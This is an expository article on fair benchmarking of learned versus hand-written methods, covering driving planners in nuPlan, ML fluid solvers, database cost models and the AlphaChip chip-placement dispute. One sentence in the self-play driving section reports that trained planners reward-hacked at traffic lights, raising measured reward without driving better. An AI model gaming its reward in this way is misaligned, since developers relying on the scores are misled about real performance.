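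The choice of traffic matters more for the stronger learned planners that followed. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PDM-Closed led Diffusion Planner, which imitates human driving, by 3.2 points in recorded traffic and 9.4 in IDM traffic. Diffusion Planner scored 6.9 points lower in IDM traffic, while PDM-Closed scored only 0.7 lower. The researchers attribute this to imitation planners learning from recorded traffic and having difficulty adapting to vehicles that behave differently.

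Even the human driver's recorded path scores lower in IDM traffic. Its score falls from 93.5 to 80.3, and the share of scenarios without an at-fault collision falls from 98.8% to 85.6%. Part of the reason must be that a recorded path, unlike a planner, cannot respond when IDM vehicles turn up where the real ones were not. The drop therefore does not measure how unrealistic the traffic is.

Recorded traffic has faults too. If the tested car drives more slowly than the human did, the vehicle behind may run into it, since that vehicle only repeats its recorded movements. If the tested car drives faster, objects can suddenly appear in front of it. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed vehicles as too aggressive and IDM vehicles, which never leave the centreline, as too passive.

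### Planners built around the metric

PDM-Closed has a second advantage in nuPlan. It chooses among its candidate paths using an internal score that, in Dauner and colleagues' words, "closely resembles the nuPlan evaluation metrics". To predict where each path would take the car, it uses the same controller, vehicle model and parameters as the simulator. *MDG* (2025), which introduces a learned planner, marks PDM-Closed in its results table as a method that uses prior knowledge or rules about the scoring.

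The IDM planner has no internal score of this kind but still beat the best learned planner of 2023 by 77 to 72 in the reactive test. Knowledge of the metric may account for some of the further 15 points that PDM-Closed gained, but the published tests do not show how many. When Dauner and colleagues removed the sideways variation between candidate paths, the reactive score fell to 89. It fell to 88 without the range of target speeds and to 86 without the forecast of other vehicles' movements. None of these changes tests the effect of the internal score. An experimenter could test it by giving PDM-Closed different but reasonable weights for that score and measuring how far its nuPlan score drops.

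The metric may also discourage useful behaviour. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and Dauner and colleagues explain that when it tried, it often collided while between two lanes, which the metric penalises heavily. A planner that stays in its lane loses little in a 15-second test but would sometimes get stuck on a real journey.

### Learned planners that train by driving

Developers can build knowledge of the metric into a learned planner as well. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL by reinforcement learning, so the planner drove the simulated car during training and experienced the results of its own errors. Its reward at each time step is

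$$r_t=RC_t\prod p_t-T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor violation such as speeding, and $T$ is an extra penalty when the drive ends in a collision or at a red light. Any serious violation ends the drive, so the planner can collect no more reward. The researchers designed the reward so that the best behaviour under it would also be the best under the benchmark's metric. In nuPlan they also added a small bonus for each time step, because a scenario continues after the car has finished its route.

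CaRL scored 91.3 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic, while PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. Both planners scored only 0.7 points lower in IDM traffic, so the large drop there is a weakness of the imitation planners in this comparison, not of learned planners in general. PDM-Closed's 1.5-point lead corresponds to roughly 18 of 1,118 scenarios.

Le Large and colleagues list a score of 93.8 in IDM traffic for GIGAFLOW, another reinforcement-learning system, and 92.12 for PDM-Closed, a difference of about 20 scenarios. Their own Mosaic planner, which combines rules and learning, reaches 94.18. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained GIGAFLOW by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and without human driving data.

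Because the cars around GIGAFLOW in training were copies of itself, its score is unlikely to come from a match between training traffic and test traffic. However, Le Large and colleagues mark the planner as closed-source, so outside researchers cannot simply rerun it on new tests.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) independently tried similar training in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using a different type of network and the map of a real city. Their planners scored below GIGAFLOW on two other benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. One cause they found was that the reward gave the planners no reason to stop at stop signs. Another was reward hacking at traffic lights, where the planners raised the measured reward without driving better. Because the researchers changed several things at once, this does not refute the GIGAFLOW result, but it suggests that the result depends on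 details of the reward.

Self-play may also produce driving that people find hard to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. IDM traffic is a weak test of this problem because its vehicles do not behave much like people either.

### Replacing the traffic with a learned model

In November 2025, Peng, Yao and colleagues introduced *nuPlan-R*, in which a learned model controls the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, while the others repeat their recorded movements. The learned model is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until realistic movements remain. The vehicles it controls can change lanes, give way and steer around obstacles.

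Peng and colleagues compared the simulated traffic with recordings by measuring how close vehicles came to colliding. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions of time to collision, IDM traffic scored 0.0615 and the learned traffic scored 0.0149. However, 4.79% of the learned vehicles left the drivable area, compared with 4.36% in the recordings and none under IDM.

The researchers then tested existing planners in both kinds of traffic. They used a random selection of scenarios and a hard selection that concentrates on rare situations:

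| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
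| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed went from leading Diffusion Planner by 6.4 points to trailing it by 8.4 when only the behaviour of the other vehicles changed. On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners improve in the new traffic, but one of them, RasterModel, did slightly worse on both sets of scenarios.

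They also report two further measures. The *success rate* is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, meaning that the car avoided every failure that cancels the score. The *pass rate* is the share in which every core part of the score, such as safety, comfort and progress, is above 0.5. On the hard scenarios in learned traffic, the results were:

| Planner | Success rate | Pass rate | Average score when above zero |
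|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 80.88% | 46.69% | 83.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 84.19% | 64.70% | 89.9 |
| PlanTF | 79.41% | 67.28% | 92.4 |

The last column is the overall score divided by the success rate. It shows that fewer complete failures explain only about a third of Diffusion Planner's 8.4-point lead over PDM-Closed, and higher scores in the scenarios without one explain the rest. PlanTF failed completely slightly more often than PDM-Closed but drove better the rest of the time. Someone who cares mainly about serious failures would therefore see little difference between the two, despite a 6-point gap in overall score.

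### Does learned traffic favour learned planners?

The new traffic could be biased in the opposite direction from the old traffic. The traffic model and Diffusion Planner share a basic network design, the diffusion transformer. Diffusion Planner also drove the tested car when Peng and colleagues measured how realistic the traffic was. If they made design choices based on those measurements, the traffic might suit that planner particularly well.

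The scores are not evidence of a bias towards diffusion models specifically. PlanTF, a transformer that does not use diffusion, gained 13.1 points on the hard scenarios, while Diffusion Planner gained 6.9. The recorded human path, which involves no network, gained 17.1. The gains more likely arise because the new traffic behaves more like the recorded traffic, which helps any planner that drives like the recorded humans. Some of the vehicles repeat their recorded movements exactly, so a recorded path fits in with them.

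Whether this counts as a bias depends on the traffic the planner will meet once deployed. If drivers there behave like those in the recordings, a planner that fits in with them has a real advantage. But that advantage may be smaller in a city with different driving habits, and a benchmark built from the recordings the planner was trained on would not reveal this.

A stronger test would run every planner against several traffic models of different designs, ideally from separate research groups. If one planner led in all of them, its lead would not depend on a single model's assumptions. So far, PDM-Closed leads on ordinary scenarios in both IDM and learned traffic, but the winner on hard scenarios depends on the traffic model. Peng and colleagues did not test CaRL or GIGAFLOW, so it is unknown how the strongest reinforcement-learning planners would perform in the learned traffic.

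### Other scenarios and simulators

The choice of scenarios can reverse a ranking even when the traffic rules stay the same. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares planners in the CARLA simulator. CaRL scored 100 and Diffusion Planner 1.5 when leaving a parking space, but CaRL scored 18 and Diffusion Planner 100 when turning left at a junction with traffic lights. In a test with only these two situations, CaRL would outscore Diffusion Planner if parking exits made up more than about 45% of the cases. The rule-based PDM-Lite scored 100 in both, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that it also receives information about the upcoming scenario that a real car would not have.

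Val14 takes up to 100 scenarios from each of 14 types, which gives rare manoeuvres much more weight than they have in everyday driving. This helps developers find weaknesses, but to estimate performance in service, they would need to weight each type by how often it occurs on the intended routes.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports mixed results from another simulator, HUGSIM. The researchers took UniAD, a learned system that processes camera images, kept its perception, and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors.

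The best textbook planner, which combines a path search with an optimiser, scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.1. All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per step than UniAD, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and did not get as far. UniAD's published scores range from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions of HUGSIM, which differ in their scenarios and scoring. That range is almost as large as the best planner's lead over UniAD, so a score from one version should not serve as the baseline for a planner tested in another.

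### From simulator to road

A simulator is most useful for choosing a planner when the planner that does better in simulation also does better on the road. Researchers seldom check this. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites a review of 38 studies with small-scale vehicles, which found that most of the studies reported successful transfer from simulation to hardware without a detailed quantitative analysis.

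A simulator may reproduce one controller's steering errors accurately and still put two controllers in the wrong order. To test a ranking, researchers have to run several methods in both simulation and the real world and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Kadian and colleagues did this and got a correlation of 0.844 after tuning the simulator's parameters. Kong and colleagues found that some controllers ranked differently on a scaled vehicle than in simulation.

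The best candidates can change places between simulation and road tests even when the two sets of scores are highly correlated. Suppose five planners score 50, 60, 70, 90 and 92 in simulation and 55, 58, 72, 88 and 84 on the road. The correlation is 0.98, but the planner that wins in simulation comes second on the road. Such a simulator is good enough to reject the weak planners, but choosing between the top two still requires road tests. The same applies to the leading nuPlan planners, whose scores differ by only one or two points.

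In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested planners in more than 7,000 simulated nuPlan scenarios and over 500 miles of driving around Las Vegas. They compared classical and learned planners with their own, TreeIRL, in which a search proposes paths and a learned model selects one. They report that TreeIRL had the best overall performance across simulation and road. This is encouraging evidence that a lead in simulation can carry over to the road, although it comes from the planner's developers and the driving was in one city.

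Jaeger and colleagues leave transferring CaRL to real cars for future work. PDM-Closed relies on detailed maps and precise object positions, which Dauner and colleagues say may not be available on the road. nuPlan's positions are more accurate than those a car can compute while driving, because the software that labelled the recordings could also use later sensor data. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions and sizes of other road users, the reactive score of the learned planner UrbanDriver fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1. They report no such test for the IDM planner, so it is unclear whether imperfect perception would narrow or widen the gap between the two planners.

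## Equal tuning, information and computing time

The Fourier neural operator, a network that predicts how fluids move, was originally claimed to be up to a thousand times as fast as a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, repeated the comparison with a more suitable standard solver and found the network was only seven times as fast. Even then, the network ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and the solver on a laptop.

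The same network can therefore look revolutionary or merely useful, depending on the baseline it is compared with. Besides the strength of the baseline, the two sides of a comparison can differ in tuning, input information, computing time, training, engineers' hours and access to the test data.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A standard solver for fluid flow divides space into cells and calculates the flow one time step after another. Smaller cells give smaller errors but take more computing. In two dimensions, a grid with a quarter of the resolution in each direction has a sixteenth as many cells and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the solver does roughly 1/64 of the work.

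McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the learned solver's speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the learned solver outperformed the standard one. They then checked those 76 against two rules.

One rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often generate training data with a very accurate solver and then time their less accurate network against that solver, which would also be faster and less accurate on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that without matching accuracy or running time, a solver run on a coarse grid could seem orders of magnitude faster than the same solver run on a fine one.

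The other rule, which takes more judgement to apply, is to use a standard method that is efficient for the equation. Six papers failed because McGreivy and Hakim could get much better performance from a different baseline themselves, three because the abstract quoted a weaker baseline than the one in the results or appendix, and thirteen because the baseline was far less efficient than the state of the art for that class of equation. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they passed the paper. They also emailed every paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Six of the replies disagreed with them, and they then changed six verdicts.

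Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The verdicts on efficiency depend on two specialists' view of the state of the art, but they passed uncertain cases, which makes it less likely that they exaggerated the problem. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller gains.

For ten papers the two researchers ran a stronger baseline themselves. These are four of the results:

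| Problem | Published result for the network | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, another network | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A quantity carried along by a flow, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

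The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases. The network still won in the other three, but by a smaller margin. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers with simple geometries, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

Papers also differ in whether they mention speed. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only five of the abstracts compared the speeds, whereas 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win for learned methods did. A reader who averages the published comparisons will therefore overestimate the learned methods even if each comparison is fair.

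When methods differ in accuracy, the best way to compare them is to run each at several settings and plot its error against computing time. Suppose that a network reaches an error of 1% in half a second and cannot do better, while a solver needs 4 seconds for 1% and 30 seconds for 0.1%. The curves then show that the network is the better choice only where an error of 1% is good enough. A single speed ratio would not show this limit.

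### Training cost and time at use

Most speed comparisons count only the time a finished network takes to give an answer. They leave out the time to generate training data, $C_{\text{data}}$, and the time to train, $C_{\text{train}}$. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times someone must use the network before it saves time overall. If the baseline takes $t_B$ per run and the network is $s$ times faster, their formula gives

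$$N=\frac{C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1-1/s)}$$

Suppose generating the data and training the network take 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds, and the baseline takes 10 seconds per run. A network that is ten times faster saves 9 seconds per run and breaks even after 20,000 runs. A network that is a thousand times faster saves 9.99 seconds per run and breaks even after about 18,000. Speedups beyond a factor of ten therefore reduce the break-even number of runs by at most 10%, while halving the time spent on data and training halves it.

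Hardware is harder to equalise. Neural networks gain a lot from GPUs, some classical algorithms gain little, and others exist only in versions for CPUs. McGreivy and Hakim consider it fairest in most cases to run both methods on the same kind of accelerator, such as a GPU. In some contexts they also accept running both on CPUs, or one on a CPU and the other on a GPU, and they ask researchers to justify their choice. For a component inside a vehicle or aircraft, both methods should be tested on the onboard computer, with the time allowed per decision in actual use.

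### Tuning and access to the test data

Most methods have settings that someone must choose, such as a network's learning rate or a rule's thresholds. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and each one's score varies between settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A team that tries one setting can expect the average score. The best of ten settings will be about 1.5 points higher, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points higher. A researcher who tries a hundred settings for a new network but runs the baseline with its defaults can report a lead of about 2.5 points over an equally good method.

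If the researcher uses the test cases to pick the winner, some of its lead may be luck that will not recur on new cases. The usual correction is to give both methods the same search budget, choose the settings on separate validation cases, and run the test once. The budget should be set in computing time or money when a single trial takes a day for one method and a second for the other.

The best-known warning about untuned baselines came from research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In 2019 Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach could reproduce only seven of 18 neural methods from leading conferences with reasonable effort. Simple methods with carefully chosen settings, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. These networks are long out of date, but researchers still leave baselines untuned.

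Experts in the baseline can often improve it more than a neutral tester would. Before publishing a chip-design method, Google's researchers corresponded with the senior developer of a rival program to get its settings right. Consulting an expert takes little effort and prevents the common complaint that the baseline was poorly tuned.

Prior information about the test can favour either side. A learned component may have trained on cases that closely resemble the test, and a rule's designer may have known the scoring formula when writing it, as with PDM-Closed in nuPlan. Experimenters can disclose what each side saw, or they can collect new test cases after both teams have stopped making changes.

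### A larger budget for the losing side

Unequal budgets do not always spoil a comparison. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compared learned and classical methods for finding a maximum independent set, the largest group of nodes in a network with no direct link between any two of them. The classical programs ran on one processor thread for up to 24 hours. The methods that use GPUs had at least one A100, a data-centre GPU, for up to 96 hours including training.

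The learned methods also trained on 4,000 graphs generated in the same way as the test graphs, which is about as favourable as a test can be. The scores are the average number of nodes found, so higher is better:

| Method | Kind | 1,000 nodes, 100 links each | 3,000 nodes, 30 links each | Hard graphs, 800–1,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReduMIS | Hand-specified solver | 66.63 | 493.13 | 42.95 |
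| iSCO | Random sampling on a GPU, no training | 66.50 | 491.62 | 41.53 |
| LwD | Learned | 63.88 | 473.25 | 32.55 |
| Greedy rule | Hand-specified | 60.63 | 451.88 | 39.16 |
| LTFT | Learned | 60.88 | 449.00 | 38.32 |
| DIFUSCO | Learned | 55.38 | 413.38 | 36.22 |

The greedy rule repeatedly takes the node with the fewest remaining links and deletes its neighbours. It is one of the simplest possible methods, yet it beat all four learned methods in the study on the hard graphs. According to Wu and colleagues, most papers on AI methods for this problem leave it out.

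One of the networks, LTFT, had largely learned the greedy rule. On most of the denser random graphs, it picked a node with the fewest links in more than 85% of its steps. Comparing LTFT only with other networks would not have revealed this.

Wu and colleagues class iSCO as an "AI-inspired" method, but it fits no parameters to data. Their closest result between the two groups therefore compares two hand-designed methods, one of which runs on a GPU. LwD, the best learned method on the random graphs, was also the oldest.

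Some of the networks' solutions were easy to improve with local search, a hand-written step that swaps nodes in and out of a finished solution. ReduMIS already includes this step. When Wu and colleagues added it to the other methods, DIFUSCO gained 29 nodes on the 3,000-node graphs, but its result of 442.75 was still below the greedy rule's 456.12 with local search. DIFUSCO's lack of local search therefore explains some of its deficit, but not most of it.

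The result is more convincing because the losing side had more hardware. The comparison is weaker on tuning, because the researchers mostly used default settings, and they say that PCQO, another untrained GPU method, might do better with a longer search. Some neural networks also ran out of training time on the larger graphs. On real graphs from Reddit and scientific collaborations, nearly every method did about equally well, probably because those graphs are easy. The greedy rule needed by far the least computing on them.

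### Input information in databases

A database system can usually answer a query in many ways. For instance, it can combine the tables in a different order, or read a whole table instead of looking entries up in an index. A cost model predicts how much work each of these plans will take, and the system runs the one with the lowest prediction. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, has a hand-written cost model with formulas for each operation.

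Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?*, replaced that model with seven learned ones in turn. To test the choice of join order, they gave each model every possible order for 70 queries and added up the actual running times of the orders it chose. Listing every order meant that no search procedure could skew the result.

With perfect choices of plan, the queries would have taken 446 seconds. They took 518 seconds with PostgreSQL 10's cost model, 530 with the best learned model (Zero-Shot) and 830 with the worst. The learned models had predicted running times more accurately than PostgreSQL's model had in an earlier test on the same database, but choosing a plan depends on ranking the plans for one query correctly, and large errors on a few bad plans can make one of them look fast.

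The version of the baseline also mattered. The model in PostgreSQL 16 chose plans that ran 24.9% slower than the optimum, compared with 18.9% for Zero-Shot and 16.2% for PostgreSQL 10. Testing against only the newer release would have favored Zero-Shot, the learned model, in total running time.

The study's most useful results concern what each model received as input. One learned model, MSCN, receives the text of the query and a sample showing which table rows pass the query's filters, but not the plan. Both inputs are the same for every join order, so MSCN predicted the same time for all of them and could not be used to choose among them, a problem that better training would not have fixed.

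PostgreSQL's formulas depend on estimates of how many rows each step will produce, which can be wrong by orders of magnitude. When Heinrich and colleagues supplied the true numbers, PostgreSQL's plans came within about 1% of the optimum in both versions, while Zero-Shot improved only slightly. A real system can't know the true row counts before running the query, so this isn't a usable method. But it suggests that the problem on this benchmark was the row estimates rather than the formulas, so a developer who wants to introduce learning should probably start with the estimates.

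Information can also flow from the hand-written model into the learned one. In a test of choosing algorithms for joining two tables, the learned model DACE picked the fastest option for 82% of queries on a film database, against 60% for PostgreSQL 10. But DACE takes PostgreSQL's cost estimates as an input, and without them its rate fell to 44%. The 82% is a good result for a hybrid system, but it doesn't show that a learned model can do without PostgreSQL's hand-written formulas.

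The training data also came from plans that PostgreSQL's optimiser had already selected, so about 90% of the table reads were full scans, and index lookups appeared only where they helped. As a result, many of the learned models favoured the index in almost every case. More examples of the same kind would not fix this, because the models need examples in which the database runs the worse option. Heinrich and colleagues found that adding training data brought no real improvement in accuracy.

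### The dispute over chip placement

The longest argument about matched resources concerns macro placement, a step in chip design. An engineer or program positions large blocks, mostly memory, on the chip before software places the millions of small cells around them. Good positions keep the wires short and let signals arrive on time.

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning method, later named AlphaChip, produced chip layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one, but does so less often as the run continues.

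AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, then receives a reward based on proxy cost, a quick estimate that combines wire length, density and congestion. It can also train on other chips before starting a new design, which its developers call pre-training.

Critics in academia and at Google tried to check the claims. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the missing parts of the method and concluded that annealing and human experts did better. Igor Markov went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, alleging that essential steps and most of the inputs were withheld from the *Nature* paper.

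The method's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected mainly that the replication had run a weakened version of AlphaChip, with far less computing power and without pre-training, which they call the method's key advantage. They also argued that training had stopped too early and that the test chips used outdated manufacturing technology. They reported that, on one public design, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version could do in six.

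The critics then repeated their study with most of these conditions changed. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* was first posted in 2023, and its current text describes the situation as of November 2025.

| Resource | *Nature* paper | First replication | Updated replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | None | Google's released pre-trained model |
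| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also trained AlphaChip for 400 iterations, twice the number Google's instructions suggest. They justify the remaining gap in GPUs and collecting processes by citing Google's own publications, according to which eight GPUs are enough at the batch size they used and more collectors speed up training without improving the result.

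The updated test covers nine cases, with three designs in each of three technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six cases, pre-trained AlphaChip in two, and AlphaChip without pre-training in one. Compared with annealing, pre-trained AlphaChip had better timing in six cases but longer wires in seven. Human experts beat it on the final measurements in five of the six cases with larger designs.

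The developers were right that pre-training matters. On the largest design in 45 nm technology, it lowered AlphaChip's proxy cost from 1.280 to 1.108. Annealing scored 1.175, so AlphaChip beat it only with pre-training. On the next largest design, pre-training lowered the proxy cost from 1.057 to 0.970, but annealing reached 0.878. Pre-training therefore did not give AlphaChip the general superiority claimed in the *Nature* paper.

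The critics had also improved their annealing program. The new version runs 80 copies and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. In 45 nm technology, it improved proxy cost over their earlier program by 9% on average and by up to 26%, using a quarter of the processor threads. Many of the differences between the methods are no larger than these gains, so any verdict against simulated annealing as a method depends on who wrote the annealing program and how long they worked on it.

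Proxy cost is an imperfect measure of layout quality. On that same largest design, a commercial tool's layout scored 1.581, far worse than AlphaChip's, but after routing it had shorter wires and much better timing. Goldie and colleagues object to comparisons with commercial software released years after their method. Their objection is fair if the goal is to judge the 2021 claim, but a company choosing a tool today needs this comparison.

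People on both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean created AlphaChip, and Kahng helped develop RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues say Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools. The developers point out that *Nature* investigated the paper, published an addendum in September 2024 and upheld the paper. The DatacenterDynamics article *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that an expert who had praised the work in *Nature* withdrew his commentary, and that Markov considers the major concerns unanswered.

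Google's strongest evidence is its own use of the method. Goldie and colleagues count 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI processors. They also report that in a blind internal study in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Google would probably not put poor layouts into such expensive chips to defend a paper. But nobody outside Google can repeat these comparisons or see how much effort went into the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues report that neither the data nor the code was fully available in November 2025.

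In 2026 the original claim remains unconfirmed on public designs, and the field has partly moved on. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trials and proposes learning from human experts' layouts instead. A public contest this year equalised computing time by giving every entrant the same limit on running time, and ranked entries on a verified leaderboard, as naveenvenkat describes in *How team Archgen Ranked First*. However, the ranking is based on proxy cost, so it shares that measure's faults. Google could settle much of the dispute by running AlphaChip on the public designs itself, as the critic Madden told Communications of the ACM.

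### Are equal budgets fair?

Defenders of learned methods can object that an equal budget favours hand-specified ones, because a network improves with more data and computing, whereas a finished rule does not. Goldie and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that AlphaChip without pre-training is a different and inferior method. It is also impossible to give every new network the decades of expert work that PostgreSQL's cost model contains.

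The objection does not apply to limits set by where the system is used. If a car has a tenth of a second to choose a path, a planner that would do better with a full second is no help. The objection is stronger for limits on development, because learned and hand-specified components use different resources to improve performance. An experimenter can address this by setting a total budget in money and letting each team divide it among experts, data and computing.

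Converting computing time to money also helps in judging whether a difference matters. On one design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours and annealing used 896. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, that is about $2,100 against $36. The difference would pay for about 21 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and a company would pay that for a better layout of a chip it plans to manufacture in quantity. The quality of the layouts therefore matters more here than the cost of computing them. AlphaChip's wires were 15% longer than annealing's, but its total timing violations were about half as large.

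Researchers can test whether a learned method would win with more resources by repeating the comparison at several budgets. If the network's lead grows or its deficit shrinks each time the budget doubles, the results support the claim that it would. Results from the studies here are mixed. Pre-training clearly improved AlphaChip, extra training data did little for the database models, and on independent-set problems the networks fell further behind as the graphs became larger. Supporters who expect a learned method to overtake its rival at a larger budget should name that budget, since otherwise no result could count against their prediction.

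Engineering hours are the hardest resource to compare because researchers seldom record them. How much they matter depends on the decision. Someone choosing a database today gets decades of work on PostgreSQL for free and can ignore the hours it took. For a company building a component from scratch, engineering hours may be the largest expense, and a network that performs nearly as well as an expert's rule after a week of training could be the better investment.

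### What a comparison should report

- The name, version and date of the baseline, and why it is the strongest one available for the task.
- Who tuned each side, how many settings they tried and on which data.
- Every input that each component received, including any output of its rival.
- The hardware and the time per decision, at equal accuracy or as a cost-accuracy curve.
- The cost of training and of producing the training data, with the number of uses needed to recover it.
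- The engineering hours on each side, even as a rough estimate.
- Which test cases, similar cases and scoring rules each team knew during development.
- All the tests the researchers ran, including those that their preferred method lost.

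## Amount of data and unfamiliar conditions

A learned component usually improves as its developers collect more examples, whereas a hand-written rule stays the same. The rule should therefore perform better when examples are scarce and worse once there are enough of them. Developers can use statistics to estimate how many are enough, provided the component works in the conditions its examples came from. If the conditions change, that estimate no longer applies, and either kind of component can fail.

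### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a component has to predict a number $y$ from some inputs $x$, such as the duration of a journey from its length and the time of day. Write $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the best prediction anyone could make from those inputs and $\varepsilon$ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$. If the developers retrained the component on a fresh set of examples, its prediction $\hat f(x)$ would come out slightly different. On average over all the training sets they might have collected, the squared error is

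$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is the gap between the component's average prediction and the best one. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. Noise is error that no component can remove.

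A fixed rule has no variance because it does not depend on any training set. Its error beyond the noise is $B$, its squared bias averaged over the inputs.

A fitted linear model multiplies each of $k$ inputs by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the true relationship is linear, this model has no bias, but it does have variance. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the coefficients that match the examples most closely, and in doing so it also matches some of their noise. With $n$ examples, $k$ coefficients can absorb about a fraction $k/n$ of the noise variance, so the model's error beyond the noise is about $s^2k/n$. The two components break even when

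$$B=\frac{s^2k}{n},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n=\frac{s^2k}{B}$$

With a noise variance of 1, ten coefficients and a squared bias of 0.05, the break-even point is 1 × 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 examples. The total errors on either side of it are:

| Examples | Fixed rule | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.001 |

A better rule raises the break-even point. If an expert halves $B$, the fitted model needs 400 examples to break even. Noisier data and extra coefficients also increase the number of examples needed.

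The calculation assumes that the examples are independent, the noise has the same variance everywhere, and squared error is the right measure. It also assumes far more examples than coefficients. For inputs that follow a bell curve, the exact excess error is $s^2k/(n-k-1)$, which moves the break-even point from 200 to 211.

The assumption that the true relationship is linear matters more. If the best possible linear model still has a squared bias of 0.04, only 0.01 remains for error from limited data, and the fitted model needs 1,000 examples to catch up with the rule. If the best linear model's bias is as large as the rule's, the fitted model never catches up.

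A neural network's parameter count does not belong in this formula. Large networks often have more parameters than examples and still predict well, because the training method favours some solutions over others. Developers can instead retrain the network on growing shares of their examples and measure its error each time. If the error levels off above that of the hand-specified rule, they need different inputs, different examples or a different model.

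### Linear models with hand-set weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how well a crude rule can do in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper model is one whose weights do not come from an optimal fit. In the simplest version, a person chooses the predictors and decides whether each counts for or against the outcome. The model then puts them on the same scale and adds them with equal weights.

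Dawes compared such models with regression, which fits the weights to data, and with human judges. The numbers below are correlations between prediction and outcome, and the regression figures come from cases that the fit had not used:

| Prediction | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
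| Grades in graduate school | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
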